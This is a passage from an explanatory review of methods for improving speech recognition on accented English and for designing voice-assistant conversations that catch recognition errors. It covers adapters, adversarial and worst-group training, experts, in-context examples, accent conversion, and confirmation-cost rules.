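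| Method | Share of weights trained | L2-ARCTIC | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 13.77 | 5.78 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 100% | 12.21 | 7.90 |
| One low-rank adapter | 0.73% | 12.32 | 6.32 |
| One adapter per accent, averaged | 1.91% | 11.77 | 5.81 |

Fine-tuning all the weights lowered the error rate by 1.6 points for second-language speakers but raised it by 2.1 points for audiobook readers. In a product whose users resembled these two groups, fine-tuning would reduce total errors only if the second-language speakers said more than about 58% of the words.

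Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. It happens because nothing in the new training penalises errors on the old kind of speech. *MEUSLI* (2026) describes a recogniser for 28 languages whose WER on Spanish rose from 4.09% to 90.34% after fine-tuning on Ukrainian. Mixing 1,000 recordings from each original language into the training data, a technique called replay, prevented most of the forgetting, and the recogniser learned Ukrainian about as well as it did without them. A company adding Scottish speech could similarly mix in recordings of its existing customers.

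Fine-tuning can also fail on accents that the new data doesn't include. When Bagat and colleagues left one accent out of training and tested on it, the fully fine-tuned Whisper did worse than the original. Dahal, Guragain and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Phonetic Experts Based Low-Rank Adaptation of Conformer Models*, got the opposite result from the same collection with a much smaller recogniser from Nvidia. Full fine-tuning cut its average WER on left-out accents from 17.9% to 12.6%. The results probably differ because Whisper had already been trained on a great variety of speech, so fine-tuning on a small amount of speech from 15 people could easily narrow the range it recognises well. The weaker recogniser still had much room to improve on second-language English in general.

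### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how much fine-tuning can change. Most of a recogniser's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and developers choose a rank of 8. A then has 8 rows and 1,024 columns, and B has 1,024 rows and 8 columns.

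1. **Compress.** A reduces the 1,024 numbers entering the layer to 8.
2. **Expand.** B turns those 8 numbers into 1,024 corrections.
3. **Add.** The layer adds the corrections to its usual output.

Training adjusts 2 × 8 × 1,024 = 16,384 numbers instead of the 1,048,576 in W, or about 1.6% as many. B starts at zero, so the recogniser initially behaves exactly as before. After training, developers can add BA permanently to W, which doesn't slow the recogniser down, or store A and B separately as an adapter and switch it on when they need it.

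In the test by Bagat and colleagues, one adapter achieved 93% of the gain from full fine-tuning with about a quarter of the harm to recognition of native speech. It changed only two of the four matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates one moment of the recording to another. Adapting all four, however, gave a WER of 13.48% on L2-ARCTIC, hardly better than no fine-tuning, and 7.16% on LibriSpeech. Training only a small number of weights therefore does not always prevent forgetting.

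Where developers put the adapter also matters. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) compared adapting the encoder, which processes the sound, with adapting the decoder, which produces the text. Adapting only the encoder gave a character error rate of 29.87% in Lelepa, the new language, and a WER of 31.26% in English. Adapting only the decoder gave 34.68% and 18.27% respectively. Because an accent mainly changes the sound, the encoder is the natural part to adapt, but it is also where developers need to check most closely for forgetting.

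Adapters save a lot of storage. The small Whisper has 244 million weights, which take up about 490 megabytes at two bytes each. Ten fully fine-tuned copies would need 4.9 gigabytes, whereas one copy with ten adapters of the smallest kind in the table would need a little over half a gigabyte.

### Supplying the accent as an input

A fine-tuned recogniser has to infer the accent from the sound. Developers can instead give the network an accent label along with the audio. The network can then interpret the same vowel differently for an Indian and an American speaker.

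Hu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *REDAT*, tested this at Amazon on 23,000 hours of speech from voice-controlled devices: 13,000 from the United States, 6,000 from Britain and 4,000 from India. They published only relative error rates. In this table, 1.000 is the error rate for native US speakers when Amazon trained on all the speech together without labels. The actual rate was below 10%.

| Training | US, native | US, non-native | British, native | British, non-native | Australian (not in training) |
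|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All speech together | 1.000 | 1.472 | 1.315 | 1.574 | 1.393 |
| Accent label as input | 0.981 | 1.528 | 1.284 | 1.540 | 1.574 |
| Adversarial | 0.985 | 1.448 | 1.293 | 1.567 | 1.373 |
| Adversarial, eight automatic groups | 0.969 | 1.472 | 1.270 | 1.465 | 1.359 |

Labels reduced errors by about 2% for native speakers in both countries, but increased them by 13% for Australians. There was no Australian label, so the researchers had to supply a wrong one. Errors also rose by 4% for non-native speakers in the United States, probably because the label described the region the data came from and not the person. Someone from Seoul who lives in Texas would have had the same label as a Texan.

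Accent labels are also hard to obtain while an assistant is in use. The assistant can ask the user, rely on a device setting or run an accent classifier, but classifiers make mistakes. The one in *AccentCL* (2026) averaged 77.6% accuracy on six kinds of English after the researchers added a seventh. Training a classifier on a new accent can also make it less accurate on earlier ones. Training one only on Spanish-accented English, to add that category, cut its average accuracy on the five older categories to 0.3%.

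*AIPNet* (2019) describes a method that needs accent labels only during training. Developers append the accent label to each training transcript, so the recogniser learns to predict the accent as well as the words. The benefit seems to be small. *Mixture-of-Experts with Intermediate CTC Supervision for Accented Speech Recognition* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports earlier results for a similar method. Its word error rate on unfamiliar accents was 23.7%, the same as with ordinary training.

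### Training the recogniser to ignore the accent

Adversarial training takes the opposite approach and tries to remove accent information inside the recogniser.

1. **Extract features.** The lower layers turn the sound into a list of numbers for each moment.
2. **Use them twice.** The upper layers turn these features into text, while a separate classifier tries to identify the accent from the same features.
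3. **Reverse the feedback.** Training improves the classifier as usual. But when its feedback reaches the lower layers, the program flips the sign, so those layers change in the direction that makes the accent harder to identify.

The update to the lower layers is:

new weights = old weights − step × (slope of transcription loss − λ × slope of accent loss)

The constant λ sets how strongly the training suppresses the accent. At zero, this is ordinary training.

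Hu and colleagues proved that, against the best possible classifier, the reversal pushes the features of all accents towards the same distribution. This doesn't guarantee fewer recognition errors. For example, if a speaker pronounces "pen" like "pin", information about the accent would help the recogniser consider both words, but features stripped of accent no longer contain that information.

On Amazon's data, adversarial training reduced errors for Australians by 1.4% compared with training on all the speech together. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 13%, but that is compared with models that needed a label. Grouping the recordings better helped more than the adversarial step alone. Amazon's three regional labels each covered a mixture of accents, so the researchers used software to sort the recordings into eight groups by sound. With these groups, non-native speakers in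 Britain had 7% fewer errors than with ordinary training. Twenty groups worked less well than eight.

Lee and colleagues list similarly modest gains for two adversarially trained models, whose WERs on unfamiliar accents were 0.2 and 0.3 points lower than those of comparable models.

The method's main advantage is that the classifier needs only accent labels, not transcripts. *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition* (2018) used 100 hours of untranscribed speech from each accent and reduced errors on those accents without making recognition of the standard accent worse. The method suits a call centre that has thousands of hours of recordings from a region and permission to use them, but can't afford to transcribe them.

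### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that supplies 5% of the speech has about 5% of the influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group-DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. In practice, each group has a weight, and after each round the program updates it:

new weight = old weight × e^(η × group's loss), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

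Here η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two accents start with weights of 50%, their losses stay at 2 and 1, and η is 1. The weight of the harder accent rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, at which point the recogniser is training almost entirely on that accent.

Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, tried this on 40 hours of conversation in 26 accents of English. They also tested a combination of ordinary training, Group-DRO and two other methods, one that discourages overconfident predictions and one that looks for patterns common to all groups. For Whisper large, the results were:

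| Training | Average WER across accents | Gap between best and worst accent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Group-DRO alone | 33.3% | 37.6 points |
| Combination | 24.1% | 30.8 points |

Group-DRO alone gave a higher average and a wider gap than ordinary fine-tuning. The combination lowered the average by 2.6 points but left the gap unchanged, and it narrowed the gap in only one of the five sizes of Whisper. But with Meta's SeamlessM4T, Group-DRO improved both figures in both sizes. The gap is an unstable measure here because it depends on only two of the 26 groups, and the groups average about an hour and a half of speech each, training and test data combined. The untuned Whisper's gap of 114 points means that its WER was above 100% for at least one accent, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning must come from stopping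 it adding words.

Group-DRO assumes that a high loss means poor recognition. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this assumption can fail because CTC, a common loss for speech, also rises with the length of the recording. In the paper's data, Spanish had many long recordings, so Group-DRO gave it a larger weight even though it was among the best-recognised languages. Some noisy or unclear recordings also keep a high loss however long training continues.

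Their version compares groups on batches with about the same total duration, roughly 50 seconds. It also divides each group's loss in the update by the group's current weight plus a constant, so a group that already has a large weight gains less. In the example with two accents, a constant of 0.1 would make the weights settle at 70% and 30% instead of letting one keep growing.

Bartelds and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model, languages and amount of data. Ordinary Group-DRO raised the worst language's error rate in seven of them and the average error rate in all 14. The corrected version lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14, by up to 47%, and the average in 13. The largest reduction was for Cantonese, where the share of wrong characters fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, which is still unusable. The groups were languages, and nobody has shown gains of this size for accents. Whisper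 also uses a different training loss, so the effect of length may not explain Swain and colleagues' poor results.

### Experts for accents and experts for sounds

A mixture of experts divides the work between several small networks, and another small network, the router, chooses which of them to use. The simplest version has no router. Bagat and colleagues trained one adapter on each of the six accents in L2-ARCTIC and averaged them. This gave the lowest error rate in their table, 11.77%, with almost no loss of accuracy on native speech. The averaged adapter can be added to the original weights, so the recogniser runs no slower.

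Averaging all six accent adapters worked better than using only the one that matched the speaker's accent. Giving the matching adapter half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other five worked best. Each adapter was trained on only three speakers, so it had probably learned their personal speech habits along with the accent, and mixing in the other adapters reduced the effect of those habits.

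Two studies from 2026 use routers with different kinds of experts. In February, Lee and colleagues assigned an expert to each accent. In October, Dahal and colleagues assigned one to each of six classes of speech sound: vowels, stops (such as "t"), fricatives (such as "s"), affricates (such as "ch"), nasals (such as "n"), and a class for sounds such as "l" and "w". An accent usually changes only some sounds, and unrelated accents can share a change, such as "v" for "w". What an expert on one class of sounds learns from one accent can therefore apply to another.

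| | Experts for accents | Experts for sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training speech | 960 hours of audiobooks, then 100 hours of Common Voice | About 16 hours of L2-ARCTIC, on an existing recogniser |
| Accents in training | Australian, Canadian, English, Scottish, US | Six second-language accents, or five when testing on the sixth |
| Choice of experts | Two for the whole recording | Two for each moment of sound |
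| Baseline | Same recogniser without experts | Same recogniser with one adapter |
| WER on accents in training | 6.9% → 5.5% | 11.33% → 10.43% |
| WER on other accents | 17.3% → 12.5% (nine accents) | 11.38% → 9.98% (each of six in turn) |

**Experts for accents.** Lee and colleagues trained their recogniser in two stages. In the first, each recording's accent label steered the router towards the expert for that accent. In the second, they removed the labels and let the router choose, so that the product wouldn't need labels. Each expert also produced a rough transcript during training, and training rewarded the router for choosing experts that transcribed well. The second stage lowered the WER on unfamiliar accents from 14.2% to 12.5%.

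The 28% relative gain on unfamiliar accents is probably an upper limit, because the version with experts had 14% more weights than the baseline. When the two models were the same size, the gain was 6% with 100 hours of training speech and 9% with 600 hours. Those same-size models were also trained without the audiobook stage, so size may not explain the whole gap between these gains and the 28%.

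Giving the router each speaker's true accent lowered the WER on familiar accents only slightly, from 5.5% to 5.2%. In a model trained on the 600-hour set, the router often sent Canadian speech to the US expert and Scottish speech to the English one. Only about 16 of those hours were Scottish, so the Scottish expert had comparatively little training data.

Dahal and colleagues' recogniser uses six experts that specialise in sounds. On accents left out of training, the experts gave a 12.3% relative improvement over a single adapter, with better results on all six accents. The recogniser needs no accent labels at any stage, and supporting a new accent doesn't require a new expert.

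It is less clear that the division by sound produced the gain. During training, a separate model labelled each moment of speech with a sound class for the router, and on L2-ARCTIC it was right only 36% of the time. The paper doesn't compare the six sound classes with six arbitrary ones, so some of the benefit may come from having more than one adapter.

The results of the study's two tests are also hard to reconcile. The untuned recogniser has a WER of 30.8% in the main test but 17.9% in the test on left-out accents, and the version with six experts does slightly better on accents missing from training than on those included in it. Dahal and colleagues don't explain this. The comparison between methods within each test can still be valid, but the results don't show that unfamiliar accents were easier. The study also didn't test native speech, so it can't show whether tuning made the recogniser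 worse at it.

These figures don't show which kind of expert is better, because the studies used different recognisers, accents and baselines. A team with a hundred hours of labelled speech could try both. For a team with a few hours and no reliable labels, experts for sounds or a plain average of adapters are more practical.

The choice of baseline can make the improvement from any of these methods look large. Mu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts with Multi-Modal and Multi-Granularity LLM Generative Error Correction*, combine an adapter for each accent with a language model that corrects the transcript using both the text and the sound. They report 67.35% fewer errors than Whisper without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same speech might have achieved much of that reduction.

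### Learning from a few examples during use

Some recognisers can adapt to a speaker without any change to their weights, which is called in-context adaptation. The assistant gives the recogniser a few recordings with correct transcripts, followed by the new recording, and the recogniser uses the examples as a guide to transcribing it.

Roll, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation*, tested in-context learning with Microsoft's Phi-4 multimodal model. Giving the model twelve examples, about 50 seconds of speech, cut the word error rate by an average of 1.2 percentage points, or 19.7% relative. Most of the benefit came from the first six to ten examples.

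| Speakers | No examples | One example | Twelve examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly American (15 people) | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| L2-ARCTIC (14 people) | 6.5% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| Spanish speakers in the US (7 people) | 12.7% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

One of the Spanish speakers, whose WER fell from 63.9% to 41.0%, accounts for more than half of the total improvement across all 36 people. Without that speaker, the average gain would be a little under 0.6 points. The second-language speakers in L2-ARCTIC, who needed help more than the Americans, gained only 0.3 points, and a single example made their results much worse. Roll and colleagues suggest that the model first has to infer the task's format. They also excluded recordings shorter than 2.5 seconds, so the results provide little evidence about commands such as "stop".

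Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2026), in *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition*, published in September, tested six models and found clearer limits. They joined all the example recordings and the new one into a single long recording, supplied the transcripts of the examples, and let the recogniser continue the text. This works even with Whisper, which has no general language model inside it. These are the WERs (%) on L2-ARCTIC for four of the six:

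| Recogniser | No examples | One random example, another speaker | Four random examples, same speaker | Four examples with similar words, same speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Phi-4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

A random example from someone else barely helped. The best examples came from the same person and shared words with the new request. To find them, the researchers transcribed the request once, searched that person's earlier recordings for similar wording, and transcribed the request again with those examples. An assistant that did this would have to run the recogniser twice for every request and store correctly transcribed recordings of each user. Each speaker in L2-ARCTIC had about an hour of such recordings, far more than most users would provide.

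The gains also shrank on spontaneous speech from meetings. When Meng and colleagues alternated recordings and transcripts, as Roll and colleagues had done, Phi-4 failed completely on the meetings because it copied text from the examples. A voice assistant that did this could repeat a user's earlier order instead of transcribing the new one. Some models also stopped benefiting when the examples and the request together exceeded the amount of audio they could handle.

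### Personal recordings and lists of names

In personal enrolment, the user reads a few phrases when setting up the device. The recordings can serve as in-context examples or as training speech for a personal adapter. The best available estimate of the benefit comes from the column with four random examples from the same speaker, which removed 7 to 15% of the errors across all six models in that study. For someone whose WER is 40%, a reduction of that size would still leave more than one word in three wrong.

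Enrolment suits a phone or a car with one main user. On a speaker shared by a family, the assistant must first recognise who is talking, or it may adapt to the wrong person. Enrolment is rarely practical for an agent that answers phone calls, because few callers would read out phrases before explaining their problem.

If a device trains an adapter and sends the changed weights to the company, those weights can reveal private information even when the recordings stay on the device. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) found that an attacker could identify the speaker's accent almost perfectly from such weights. The attack worked because unfamiliar accents cause larger and more distinctive changes. After the researchers trained the shared model on just 137 recordings from ten accents, the attacker identified no accent more than 20% of the time.

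Lists of expected names address a narrower problem. A clinic's phone agent knows who has an appointment today, so it can raise the score of those names while the recogniser compares possible transcripts:

score = fit to the sound and language + bonus for each listed name

Suppose the recogniser gives "Mrs Butter Charger" a score of −8 and "Mrs Bhattacharya" a score of −9, where higher is better. If "Mrs Bhattacharya" is on a list of names that receive a bonus of 2, her name's score rises to −7 and the recogniser chooses it. The same bonus can also make the recogniser output a name that nobody said, and the risk grows with the length of the list. Developers should therefore test the bonus on calls that contain none of the names, and limit the list to people who could plausibly be calling.

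Fine-tuning on unusual words is a riskier alternative. *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Whisper to translate rare Chinese words destroyed its ability to transcribe Chinese. Blending the fine-tuned weights with the originals avoided much of the damage. If the recogniser contains a language model, training on text alone may be enough for ordinary vocabulary. *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that training on banking text improved recognition of banking speech with little loss on other topics, while training on paired recordings and transcripts caused a greater loss. A bank could train on its customers' typed queries without recording anyone.

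### Converting the accent before recognition

Accent conversion changes the speech rather than the recogniser. *Streaming Non-Autoregressive Model for Accent Conversion and Pronunciation Improvement* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that works while the person is still talking.

1. **Analyse.** One network extracts the speech sounds and pitch from the recording.
2. **Correct.** Another changes the sounds to those a native speaker would have produced.
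3. **Speak.** A synthesiser produces the result in the user's own voice.

The researchers needed recordings of the same person saying each sentence in both accents to train the system. Almost no such recordings exist, so they made the native-accented versions with a synthesiser that copied each learner's voice, timing and pitch. *Adaptive and High-Fidelity Matching Algorithm for Retrieval-Based Accent Conversion* (2026) describes an approach that needs no training speech in the user's accent. It replaces each piece of the user's speech with the closest match from recordings in the target accent.

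Nguyen and colleagues' conversion cut a recogniser's WER from 18.3% to 14.1%, but added a delay of 0.8 seconds because the system needs the audio that follows a sound to correct it. A version without access to that later audio raised the WER to 33.5%, nearly double the original. In an assistant, the 0.8 seconds would add to the silence it already waits for before replying.

The gain may not carry over to ordinary use. The test had one speaker for each of six accents, and the researchers selected sentences that their recogniser had transcribed poorly. They had also trained the converter on transcribed speech from 18 other people in the same collection. A team with those recordings could have fine-tuned the recogniser on them instead, and the study doesn't compare the two approaches. Conversion can also pass on errors, as cascades do. If the converter turns "fifteen" into a clear "fifty", the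 recogniser can't recover the original word. Conversion therefore makes most sense when the recogniser is a vendor's closed service that the team can't fine-tune.

The ethical objection is that conversion treats one accent as correct and the user's as a fault. This system converted speech to the pronunciation of a single American speaker. The objection is weaker if only software receives the converted speech, because nobody hears the user differently, and much stronger if the company plays it to staff or stores it as a record of the call. An accent can be part of who a person is, and the company may have replaced it without asking. Supporters can answer that some people calling their bank care more about being understood than about keeping their accent. That argument supports offering conversion as a choice, not applying it by default to everyone a classifier labels non-native.

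### Choosing a method

The right method usually depends on what a team lacks.

| Constraint | Reasonable choice | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours of transcribed speech | Low-rank adapters, averaged across accents | Adapters that learn individual voices |
| Plenty of speech, few transcripts | Adversarial training | Small gains |
| No accent labels during use | Averaged adapters, or experts with a router | Accents missing from training |
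| One group far behind the rest | Worst-group training with corrected weights | A higher average error rate |
| No room for extra delay | Adapters merged into the recogniser | Conversion and long examples both add delay |
| Little memory | One recogniser with small adapters | Loading the wrong adapter for a speaker |
| A closed recogniser | A list of names, if the vendor accepts one | Names that nobody said |

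A team with enough transcribed speech can start with ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of new and old recordings, since more elaborate methods often improve on it by only a few per cent. Any other method then has to beat that version on new speakers from the target group, on an accent absent from training, and on customers the product already serves well. If an adapter does better for the target group but worse for existing customers, the team can load it only for users who choose it and keep the original recogniser for everyone else.

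## Designing the conversation so that errors are caught

Better training reduces recognition errors but doesn't eliminate them, and users have to deal with the rest. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects how they handle these errors. The speakers took part in Atlanta, Miami Beach and Tucson and on the Gulf Coast, and most were African American, Creole, Caribbean or Native American.

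| Response when the technology fails | Share who do it | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 82.8% | 215 |
| Speak louder | 72.9% | 129 |
| Slow down | 71.3% | 129 |
| Do the task by hand | 69.0% | 129 |
| Change the words | 59.7% | 129 |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8% | 215 |
| Imitate the assistant's way of speaking | 26.5% | 215 |
| Ask another person to do it | 21.9% | 215 |

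The smaller number is for options that the Atlanta questionnaire didn't include. The sample wasn't random. Recruiters used flyers, online adverts, word of mouth, a conference of Black engineers and a university campus, so the percentages describe only these 215 people, not their dialect groups. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who repeat themselves to machines too. "Stop using" is ambiguous, because everyone in the sample said they regularly used voice technology. Many of them had presumably given up on one product or one attempt.

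Some participants change their accent as well as their volume. One from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction* (Cuadra, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which people over-pronounced their words for a machine and often became harder to recognise. Even so, 75.5% of those who answered the question told Liang and Wassink that they would give voice samples to improve recognition, though one of them felt they should be compensated.

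Repeating a request often fails. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) followed older people who used Alexa at home for a month. They tried again after 238 of 346 errors, and the first retry resolved 107. They then gave up on 43 of the remaining 131 and kept trying on the other 88, eventually resolving 53. Overall, they never resolved 186 errors, more than half of the total.

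Task success alone doesn't measure the effort users make to be understood. If a caller has to say an address three times in an unnatural accent before an order goes through, the order still counts as a success. The success rate can even rise when people give up. Suppose 80 users succeed with 95% of their requests and 20 users with 50%, for an average of 86%. If ten of the second group leave, the average rises to 90% although the product hasn't improved. A team should therefore also report how many requests succeed at the first attempt, how many extra turns users need (as TRACE does), and how many people stop trying.

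### Six ways to catch an error

| Design choice | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm before acting | "Sending it to one-five Oak Street. Is that right?" | Adds a turn even when the assistant is right |
| Ask only for the doubtful item | "What is the street number?" | The assistant has to know which item is in doubt |
| Show the transcript | A phone displays "timer: 50 minutes" | No help to someone who is driving |
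| Accept spelling or touch | A caller types an order number on the keypad | The recogniser can mishear spoken letters too |
| Wait longer before endpointing | One second of silence instead of half a second | Slower replies |
| Hand over to a person | A member of staff takes over the call | Staff time and queues |

A confirmation works only if the user can hear the mistake, so reading a number back as "one-five" is safer than "fifteen". For a low-stakes action such as setting a timer, the assistant can announce the value while it acts, and the user needs to speak only if the value is wrong. A displayed transcript should include the values in the tool call, since a user can approve a correct transcript and still get the wrong action.

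A narrow question saves the user from repeating words the assistant already has. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) presents PARDON, a system that asks such questions automatically.

1. **Score each word.** While the recogniser is transcribing, a small network estimates the chance that a cleaner repetition would fix an error at that point.
2. **Find the stretch.** Software groups neighbouring doubtful words, weighing the errors it might fix against a cost for each interruption and each repeated word.
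3. **Ask.** The system quotes the words on either side of the gap and asks what the speaker said in between.
4. **Replace.** A language model uses the reply to rewrite that stretch and nothing else.

The recogniser had a word error rate of 30% on distant recordings of meetings. PARDON removed 16% of these errors when a headset recording of the same words was used as the reply, and 23% when the replies were synthetic. A language model that corrected the transcript without asking for a reply removed 6%.

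PARDON's gains required frequent interruptions. The researchers counted each interruption as 1 and each repeated word as 0.05, and the total was about 6 per minute. That could mean, for example, five interruptions and 20 repeated words, and few people would tolerate a question every 12 seconds. An assistant that handles one short request at a time has fewer occasions to interrupt, but Parashar and colleagues didn't test one, and no live speaker answered their questions.

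Asking callers to spell out names is an imperfect fallback, since the agents in τ-Voice still got names wrong when callers did this. Letting callers type on a keypad or touchscreen avoids the speech recogniser altogether.

The best length of pause before an assistant replies differs between users. Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, cite a finding that non-native speakers appreciate a longer pause, while native speakers find it disruptive. A device with personal enrolment could store a pause length for each user. A phone agent could wait longer only before an action that is hard to undo. Ivry and colleagues mention a benchmark in which an early tool call can keep an outdated destination even after the user has corrected it.

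If the user repeats a request once and it fails again, the assistant should offer another method, such as the keypad or a member of staff. In the Alexa homes, users eventually resolved only 40% of the errors that remained after the first retry. The member of staff should receive whatever the caller has already confirmed, so that the caller doesn't have to start again.

### How an assistant should admit a mistake

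Cuadra and colleagues tested whether an assistant helps users by noticing its own errors. They had 101 university students ask Alexa to do four things, such as play relaxing music. They scripted whether Alexa made mistakes, such as playing heavy metal, and whether it then tried to repair the exchange by asking, "You don't seem pleased. Did I get that wrong?" The students then rated how successful, efficient and frustrated they felt. This table gives the drop in those feelings, in standard deviations, compared with students whose Alexa made no mistakes and attempted no repairs.

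| What Alexa did | Drop |
|---|---|
| Attempted a repair when nothing was wrong | 0.89 |
| Made mistakes and repaired them | 1.44 |
| Made mistakes and didn't repair them | 3.75 |

An unrepaired mistake was therefore about four times as damaging as an unnecessary repair. Unnecessary repairs also made Alexa seem anxious. But the scripted repairs succeeded, so the study can't show how people feel when an assistant asks what went wrong and then fails again.

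The same errors can affect some users more than others. Wenzel et al. (2023) asked 54 Black and 54 white people who regularly used voice technology to speak over Zoom to an assistant whose replies the researchers secretly chose. The assistant got five of 14 requests wrong for half of each group, for instance by starting a 13-second timer instead of a 30-second one, and one wrong for the other half.

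Black participants who encountered more errors were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem and felt less positive. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 among Black participants who encountered only one error. White participants' ratings didn't differ significantly (5.06 with more errors and 4.77 with fewer). Their self-esteem was also lower with more errors, but the difference was smaller.

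Because the errors were identical, worse recognition can't explain the difference. Wenzel et al. argue that being misunderstood reminds Black users of stereotypes about how they speak. That fits the results, although the experiment measured only immediate reactions in a staged session. *I don't think these devices are very culturally sensitive* (Mengesha, Sublewski and Tuennerman, 2021), an earlier study of African American users, also found that recognition failures had harmful psychological effects. Voice assistants might therefore harm some groups more than others even if error rates were equal.

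Wenzel and Kaufman asked 16 people in Pittsburgh who had previously had trouble with a voice assistant to write the error messages they would like to hear. Most of the participants had more than one language or culture. Several wanted a short question about the missing item, such as "For what time should I set the lunch reminder?", or a choice between two options. Many of the messages also blamed the assistant, as in "I might have misheard you".

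Some participants wrote compliments into their messages, while others found praise from a company's product strange or even offensive. Several felt that an assistant would invade their privacy by mentioning their cultural heritage. Wenzel and Kaufman nevertheless recommend occasional affirmations about other parts of a person's identity, such as their taste in music. They base this advice mainly on research about stereotypes, and the study didn't test whether such messages make anyone feel better. An offer to switch to another language is safer, because it may also solve the recognition problem.

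Apologies have somewhat better support. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) reports that people in an earlier shopping experiment preferred a serious apology that accepted blame to one that lacked either quality. But the apology written on this model for the 2023 study is 29 words long, which would be tiresome after every misheard item. An apology also doesn't correct the error. *AI Apology* (2024), a research review, notes that many of the repairs demonstrated so far require the user to do the work.

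An assistant that says "Sorry, I missed the street number. What is it?" accepts the fault and briefly asks for the one thing it needs. If it says "Please speak more clearly" instead, it blames the user and encourages the over-pronunciation that can make recognition worse. None of these studies tested whether better wording reduces the effects that Wenzel et al. measured, so a team should test its messages with the users who will hear them most often.

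### When a question is worth its cost

Every question delays someone whose request the assistant may have understood perfectly. A simple rule weighs that delay against the damage from acting on a mistake. The assistant should ask when:

chance of error × cost of error > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong order costs £20, and the user's time and annoyance in answering a question are worth 50p. The assistant should ask if the chance of a wrong order is above 0.50 / 20, or 2.5%. At 10%, ordering without asking loses £2 on average, so the assistant should ask. At 1%, it loses 20p on average, so the assistant should place the order. The chance of mishearing a word like "please" can be ignored because it doesn't change the order.

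The rule assumes that the question always catches the error. If it does so only some of the time, the threshold is higher:

threshold = cost of asking / (cost of error × chance that the question catches it)

If the question catches 80% of errors, the threshold for asking it is 3.1%. If it catches 45%, which was the success rate of first retries in the Alexa homes, the threshold is 5.6%. A question that catches fewer errors is worth asking less often, which is another reason to offer a keypad.

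Developers can also reduce the cost of an error. If letting customers cancel an order within ten minutes lowers the average cost of a wrong order to £2, the threshold for asking rises to 25% and most of the questions become unnecessary.

For requests with no obvious price, the students' reactions to Alexa give a rough threshold for when to ask. Asking carries a penalty of 0.89 if nothing is wrong and 1.44 if there is a mistake, while staying silent carries a penalty of 0 or 3.75. The expected penalties are equal when the chance of a mistake is 0.89 / (0.89 + 3.75 − 1.44), or about 28%, and above that, asking is better. An assistant that asked about music as readily as about a £20 order would annoy people for little benefit.

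### More questions for some users, and worse estimates

Even with perfect estimates, the rule means more questions for people whose speech the recogniser often gets wrong. Suppose the chance of error exceeds 2.5% for 10 of every 100 orders from southern English callers and for 40 of every 100 from Scottish callers. If the time and annoyance of each question are valued at 50p, the total per 100 orders is £5 for the southern English callers and £20 for the Scottish callers. Parashar and colleagues warn that PARDON could interrupt speakers with underrepresented accents more often, but they haven't measured whether it does.

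Changing the cost assigned to a question doesn't remove the unfairness. One could argue from the experiment with Black and white users that this cost should be higher than 50p for some people. If it is £1 for them, the threshold for asking doubles to 5%, and they get fewer questions but more wrong orders. Their burden shrinks only if the recogniser makes fewer errors for their group or the questions become easier to answer, for example with two buttons on a screen.

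The confidence scores may also be less accurate for the same people. Suppose the recogniser gives an order a score of 98%, so the assistant doesn't ask for confirmation. If such orders are right 98% of the time for one accent but only 90% for another, the second group loses an average of £2 per order. This could easily happen if developers adjusted the scores using speech from the majority.

Confidence scores can miss many errors even before anyone compares accents. On the meeting recordings, Parashar and colleagues tested a common score based on how evenly the recogniser spreads its probability over possible outputs. With the threshold set so that 70% of the warnings were right, this score flagged only 4% of the errors that a clearer recording would have fixed, while PARDON's scorer flagged 32.5%. When they allowed half the warnings to be false, the common score flagged 23.8% and PARDON's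 scorer flagged 61.7%.

A team can check its scores by counting the wrong orders in each accent group among those the assistant would have placed without asking a question. With 1,000 orders in a group and a true error rate of 2.5%, the margin of error is about ±1 percentage point. It is wider if the same callers appear repeatedly.

If that many orders aren't available, confirming every expensive order is safer than relying on the score. When 5% of orders would be wrong, a confirmation that catches every error saves an average of £1 per order and costs 50p. Every group then gets the same first question, although people with more errors will still have more to correct.

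### Whether models ask when they should

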